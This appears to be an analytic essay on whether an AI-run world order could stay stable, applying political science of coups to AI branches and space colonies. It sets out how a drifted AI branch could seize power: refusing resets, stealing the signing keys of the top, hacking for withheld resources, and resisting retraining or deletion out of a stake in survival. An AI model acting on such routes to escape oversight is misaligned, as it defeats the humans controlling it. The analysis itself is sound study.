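Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift if it wanted to. Their claim concerns what a well-resourced order could do and does not predict what a real one would do. They are more confident that an order could store its goal and defend itself against outsiders than that it could keep its systems loyal. They know of no credible objection to total stability but admit that their arguments do not identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

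They are most confident about an order that lasts millions of years on Earth, because such an order could stop changing altogether. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, they also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They think their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent for this.

The design dates from 2022, before the measurements of correlated errors described above. Those measurements weaken the case for redundant copies more than the case for resets. A vote fails when most of the voters have drifted the same way, but a reset removes drift from each system no matter how many others share it. If the order resets its systems often enough and keeps control of the resets, the main remaining danger is a flaw that was already in the saved state when the order approved it.

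## How a divergent part could gain independent power

To gain independent power, a divergent part needs resources that it controls, other parts that join it or at least stand aside, and some way to survive the top's response. A reset works only on a system that the top can still reach, so a security branch that ran on its own computers, made its own electricity and guarded both could refuse a reset. It would then have to hold out against the rest of the order, and how hard the other parts fought would depend partly on which side they expected to win.

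### Supplies and weapons

None of the three branches could easily operate without the others. The security branch has weapons but gets its electricity from the grid. With 40 days of fuel, it would have to capture some power stations before the fuel ran out or give up. The energy branch could black out every radar on Earth, but it couldn't stop an armed patrol from entering its control rooms. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also depended on infrastructure they didn't control. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so most of their activity stopped when their runs ended.

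Mutual dependence among its parts makes rebellion harder, but it also makes the order fragile. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could keep everything it needs to recover, including its AI systems and resources, in many places across the Earth, so that no local disaster could destroy it. But a site with everything needed to rebuild the order could also operate independently. The top of the order could withhold one essential item from each site, such as the codes that unlock weapons, though the site might then be unable to recover if a disaster destroyed the top.

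A part could also seize resources instead of storing them. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure mainly about hacking, because an attack might cause worldwide problems in a centralised world but not in a decentralised one. If the whole grid runs the same software, a part that finds one flaw could gain more power in an hour than it would by hoarding fuel for years.

### Why others join a coup

The political scientist Naunihal Singh examined coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 for his book *Seizing Power* (2014). As Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains, he treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing, rather than as a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins. An officer who picks the losing side may be shot, so he has to guess what the other officers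 will do.

The energy branch might face the same choice if the security branch revolted. Say that it prefers the top, so that siding with the top is worth 10 if the top wins, while siding with the rebels is worth only 6 if they win. Siding with the loser is worth nothing. If *q* is the chance that the rebels win, the energy branch does better to join them when

6*q* > 10(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above 62.5 per cent. If the research branch reasons the same way, a false report that the revolt has nearly succeeded could bring both branches over and make itself true, although both wanted the top to win.

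This is why plotters try to capture broadcasting stations. Singh says in a 2016 radio interview, On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, that a coup has to appear inevitable. A public broadcast also shows every commander that the others have heard it too, which a private message does not. He thinks the plotters in Turkey that year were wrong to have a newscaster read an anonymous statement, because viewers can infer that a general who shows his face believes he can win. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it.

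Beth Rabinowitz, another political scientist, is only partly convinced. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, she points out that the Turkish plotters did seize several news organisations and still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messages but lost when loyal mid-level officers arrested them. She suspects that a government's legitimacy may decide whether anyone believes the plotters. Her objection fits the example, because no rumour could make the energy branch change sides if it valued standing by the top at 6 or more even in defeat.

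### Which features carry over to AI

An AI system that cared only about the top's success would not fear being on the losing side, so it would have no reason to join the likely winner. But it would have to know who the top was, and plotters could exploit this by stealing the keys that sign the top's orders. Loyal systems would then carry out the plotters' orders in the belief that they came from the top, and the plotters would not need to convince them that the revolt would succeed. In an AI-run order, those keys may matter more to plotters than any broadcasting station.

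Systems with goals of their own would have a stake in who wins, since the winner could retrain or delete them. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models a similar danger among human elites. In the model, the winners purge the losers, so undecided people act early instead of waiting. The elites' influence comes from weapons, command and closeness to power, and numbers alone add nothing. By this reasoning, a billion scheduling systems would matter less in a revolt than a few systems that control missiles or guard the top's computers.

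Capozza also finds that selective terror protects a regime while indiscriminate terror brings it down. Resets may work similarly. If the top erased ten years of experience from a whole branch whenever one system drifted, systems that had done nothing wrong would have a reason to join a revolt. If it reset only those that failed a test, the others could stay safe by passing.

Human coups usually involve little bloodshed. Singh's interviews suggest that officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or make them fight their comrades. AI systems with saved copies might have less reason for restraint. Shulman's superorganisms, for example, could treat the loss of 90 per cent of their members as routine. A revolt that human officers would end by surrendering might become a battle between AI systems.

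Thinking speed would also matter. According to a passage quoted in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016), Singh counts a coup as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would experience that week as about 19 years. If a human parliament were at the top, the plotters would have about 11 months of thinking time while its members slept for eight hours.

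### A guard stronger than the ruler

Any force strong enough to protect a ruler may also be strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) argues that the usual version overlooks the fact that a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies.

In their model, the ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. Let *s* be the strength of the general's army and *T* the strength of the enemy. The general wins a coup with probability *s*/(*s* + 1) and defeats the enemy with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to him, serving loyally is worth *b*, and a coup costs him *c*. He therefore rebels if

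*s*/(*s* + *T*) × (*s*/(*s* + 1) − *b*) > *c*.

McMahon and Slantchev use *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3 in their graphs. With an army four times as strong as the ruler's defences, the general's prospects are as follows.

| Strength of the enemy (*T*) | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

A strong enemy keeps the general in this model loyal, but a singleton has no outside enemy. The model's threat level, *T*, also includes domestic threats, so a security branch that feared revolts elsewhere would have some reason to stay loyal. If *T* were 0, the top would have to keep the branch no more than about 1.2 times as strong as the top's own defences. That might be acceptable, since an order without enemies has little use for a large army.

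In the model, the ruler can always prevent a coup by limiting the army if she and the general both know how strong the enemy is. But if only the general knows that the enemy is weak, the ruler gives the army more weapons than it needs, and the general can use them against her. In the three-branch order, the security branch would be the first to know that there were no threats.

McMahon and Slantchev think such disagreements probably grow during a long peace, so their model predicts that coups become more likely. They also suggest that a regime could be in grave danger if a large threat suddenly ended, because the army would still have everything it needed to fight. An order that has just defeated its last rival and become a singleton would be in this position.

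One piece of advice for rulers is to appoint the most competent generals and limit their resources. Saddam Hussein kept or promoted at least 19 of his 27 most senior commanders after the war with Iran, although they had become experienced enough to be dangerous to him. The advice may suit AI guards less well, because a very capable guard might hack to get whatever resources its superiors withheld.

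A guard can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the dictator. The security branch might likewise stand aside while the energy branch cut off the top's electricity. The security branch would be taking a risk, though, because the energy branch could retrain it afterwards.

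### Would aligned AI put an end to coups?

*AGI and Lock-in* divides internal rebellions into those that a state's essential supporters launch or permit and those that succeed despite their opposition. It argues that no supporter would launch or permit a coup if AI systems aligned with the institution's goal did all the critical work, and that nobody else could overthrow the institution if it was powerful enough.

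The claim about supporters is true almost by definition. Finnveden and colleagues call a system "aligned" if it departs from the goal only by accident and never acts in order to destabilise the institution. A security branch that launched a coup would not be aligned, so the claim is no reason to expect the branch to stay loyal. That reason has to come from their proposals for testing, supervising and resetting systems, which make loyalty more likely but don't guarantee it.

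Their case against outside rebels is more substantial. If loyal systems produce the energy, goods and weapons, everyone else could stop working without bringing the institution down. Loyal systems could also outnumber everyone else by enough to give each person a watcher. In 2022, computing hardware about as powerful as a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people all year would cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade in the past. Even at the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall to about $19 trillion after two decades. The authors think much less surveillance would probably be enough, although a watcher might fail to understand the plans of a more capable AI.

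This argument, too, assumes that the institution can produce any number of "stably-aligned agents". The institution could tolerate a disloyal 1 per cent scattered across all three branches, because the other 99 per cent would have an overwhelming advantage. But if the disloyal 1 per cent made up the entire security branch, they might hold every weapon, which would give them the dominance that protects those at the top from outsiders.

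### Distance as a fast mind experiences it

For minds that think a thousand times faster than humans, signal delays feel a thousand times longer.

| Route | One-way delay at the speed of light | The same delay to a mind sped up a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway round the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 67 seconds |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 2 to 15 days |
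| Earth to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years |

The top could still govern the Earth, where a fast mind would wait only about a minute for a message. *From territorial scale to distributed agency* argues that even the delay to the Moon forces people to leave real-time decisions to AI on the spot. A fast mind at the nearest star would have 4,200 years of thought before its question reached the top.

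These figures exaggerate how much a rebel could do before the top responded, because faster thinking does not speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. But distance would still protect a colony when the delay is measured in ordinary years. If a colony at the nearest star rebelled, the top would find out 4.2 years later, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 years to arrive. The colony would therefore have about 46 years before it had to fight. If its industry doubled every five years, it would be about 600 times as large when the fleet arrived.

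*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) treats such physical limits as constraints on any government's authority over other star systems. A garrison sent with the colonists could respond much faster than a fleet. But the garrison would be another part of the order that could drift, and the top of the order could not watch it either.

### Selection among colonists

Competition at the frontier might also make colonies drift apart. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines a wave of colonisation in which each colony launches "seeds" towards more distant stars. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, only the colonists that can sustain the highest average speed will tend to stay near the leading edge. Behaviour at the frontier then depends on what made those colonists fast, even if their founders wanted something else.

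A small advantage in speed would be enough for a drifted group to gain independent power. If loyal colonists advance at 50 per cent of the speed of light and the drifted group at 51 per cent, the drifted group will be 100 light years ahead after 10,000 years. By then it will reach each new star about 200 years before the loyal colonists.

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome of space colonisation depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. A singleton is one way to coordinate, and Bostrom lists preventing a wasteful colonisation race among its advantages. But the singleton would have to keep control of its colonists while they moved away at enormous speed.

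Finnveden and colleagues reply that the distances need not matter if every expedition carries an agreed procedure for settling differences and the original values, protected by error correction. Selection acts only on differences, so it would have little effect on expeditions with identical goals. Once the order held every reachable star, a breakaway group would have no unclaimed territory in which to grow strong.

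This reply works if drift is extremely rare, but a galaxy provides many chances for it. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If each had a colony and one colony in a million had the wrong goal, there would be about 100,000 such colonies. Drift alone would not produce Hanson's race, though, because these colonies would take over the frontier only if the change in their goals also made them faster and unclaimed stars remained.

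### Colonies with the same values but no common command

Two colonies might share the same goal and still have no authority above them both. Bostrom's definition seems to support opposite conclusions about whether they form a singleton, because independent colonies within reach of each other rule one out, while shared values can create one without any ruler.

Suppose both colonies want to protect as many lives as possible, and a third star has enough material for only one project. One colony wants to build an early-warning telescope there, and the other wants shelters. They have different evidence, which takes years to send between them. If both follow a stored procedure for resolving the dispute, that procedure is the highest authority in the broad sense, and the colonies can count as one singleton. If either would ignore the procedure whenever it felt sure of its own answer, there are two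 highest authorities that usually agree.

Colonies with shared values would also have to be able to prevent threats. Suppose a third colony drifted and began to build weapons. The others could have agreed in advance how much each would contribute to stopping it, and they would not need a commander to enforce the agreement. But if defence were so easy that no colony could ever conquer another, the others could not stop it from breaking away, so the colonies would stay united only as long as they all kept the same values.

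### How small would the yearly risk have to be?

If an order has the same small chance *r* of breaking up each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*rn*). With a yearly risk of one in a million, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. A 99 per cent chance would require a yearly risk of about one in 100 million.

Countries fall far short of this. By 2016 there were at most about three coup attempts a year worldwide, down from roughly 12 in the 1960s, according to figures in On the Media's interview. Capozza puts the success rate near one half. If half of three yearly attempts succeeded, the average risk across about 200 countries would be 0.75 per cent a year, about 750,000 times too high. The comparison is rough, because some countries are much more prone to coups than others and no country has AI systems that it can reset.

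Even natural disasters might be too common. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimated one-in-10,000 chance that they destroy humanity or permanently wreck its civilisation this century, or about one in a million per year. It predicts that an AI civilisation would survive most of them. An asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption does much of its damage by filling the air with dust and killing plants, but AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

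The assumption of constant risk may be too pessimistic. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an order could start with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to make itself safer. It could also learn from each failed revolt. Suppose the yearly risk is one in 1,000 in the first century and halves every century after that. The risks for each century (0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on) then add up to 0.2 over all future time. The order would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting for ever, and most of the danger would come in its first two centuries.

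That result depends on the risk continuing to fall without limit. At this rate, it would reach one in a million a year after about a thousand years. If it then stayed at that level, the chance of surviving the next million years would again be 37 per cent. The risk could also rise as the order spread. If each of 1,000 colonies had a one in 100 million chance of breaking away each year, the chance that at least one did would be about one in 100,000 a year.

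Some risks are correlated across years because they depend on something fixed at the start, such as whether a saved state has a hidden flaw. Suppose there is an even chance that the saved state has a flaw, and that an order's yearly risk of failure is one in a million with the flaw and one in a billion without it. A flawed order would almost certainly not last 100 million years, but a sound one would have a 90 per cent chance, so the overall chance is about 45 per cent. Using the average risk for every year would wrongly suggest that the order had practically no chance. For such an order, checking the saved state before the first copy starts work may do more good than millions of years of supervision.

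### When a revolt ends in capture or fragmentation

In the three-branch order, suppose the top tells the security branch to stand down and the branch refuses. If the energy branch cuts off the security branch's electricity and its patrols run out of fuel, the revolt ends in agency loss. If the other branches obey no one while they wait to see who will win, the order is paralysed. Under uniform drift, all three branches and the top would have come to value security above everything else, and there would be no revolt because the top would never have told the security branch to stand down.

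The security branch is likely to capture the order if it can seize the top, where the order makes its decisions, and the other branches can't manage without the top. It might take over the top's computers and signing keys in a few minutes. Loyal systems would obey the signed commands, and systems with goals of their own would obey because they expected the others to. The settlements on Mars might learn of the coup only after it was over. If they still relied on Earth for spare parts, they would probably have to accept the new top.

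Fragmentation becomes more likely if Mars has its own reactors, factories and weapons. The energy branch there could refuse the new orders, and an invasion fleet would probably need months to arrive. If each planet is easier to defend than to attack, both sides could survive indefinitely, because the advantage that protected the original order from outsiders might protect two rival governments from each other just as well.

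Some protections against capture make fragmentation or paralysis more likely. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* reports political scientist Erica De Bruin's finding that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep separate forces outside military command. But two forces strong enough to stop each other's coups could also hold territory against each other. Requiring several branches to sign every important order would prevent one thief from taking over, but it would also let any branch whose signature was required block decisions from the top.

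Writers disagree about how bad it would be to have many independent powers in space. An essay in Nautilus, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, argues that colonising space could make human extinction more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres's version of this argument, calls his picture of the dangers largely flawed. Either way, a break-up might be hard to reverse. Shulman expects that a singleton would have to form before its members dispersed in space, because forming one afterwards might be infeasible. If Earth and Mars separated and each sent colonists to different stars, their descendants would have the same difficulty reuniting.
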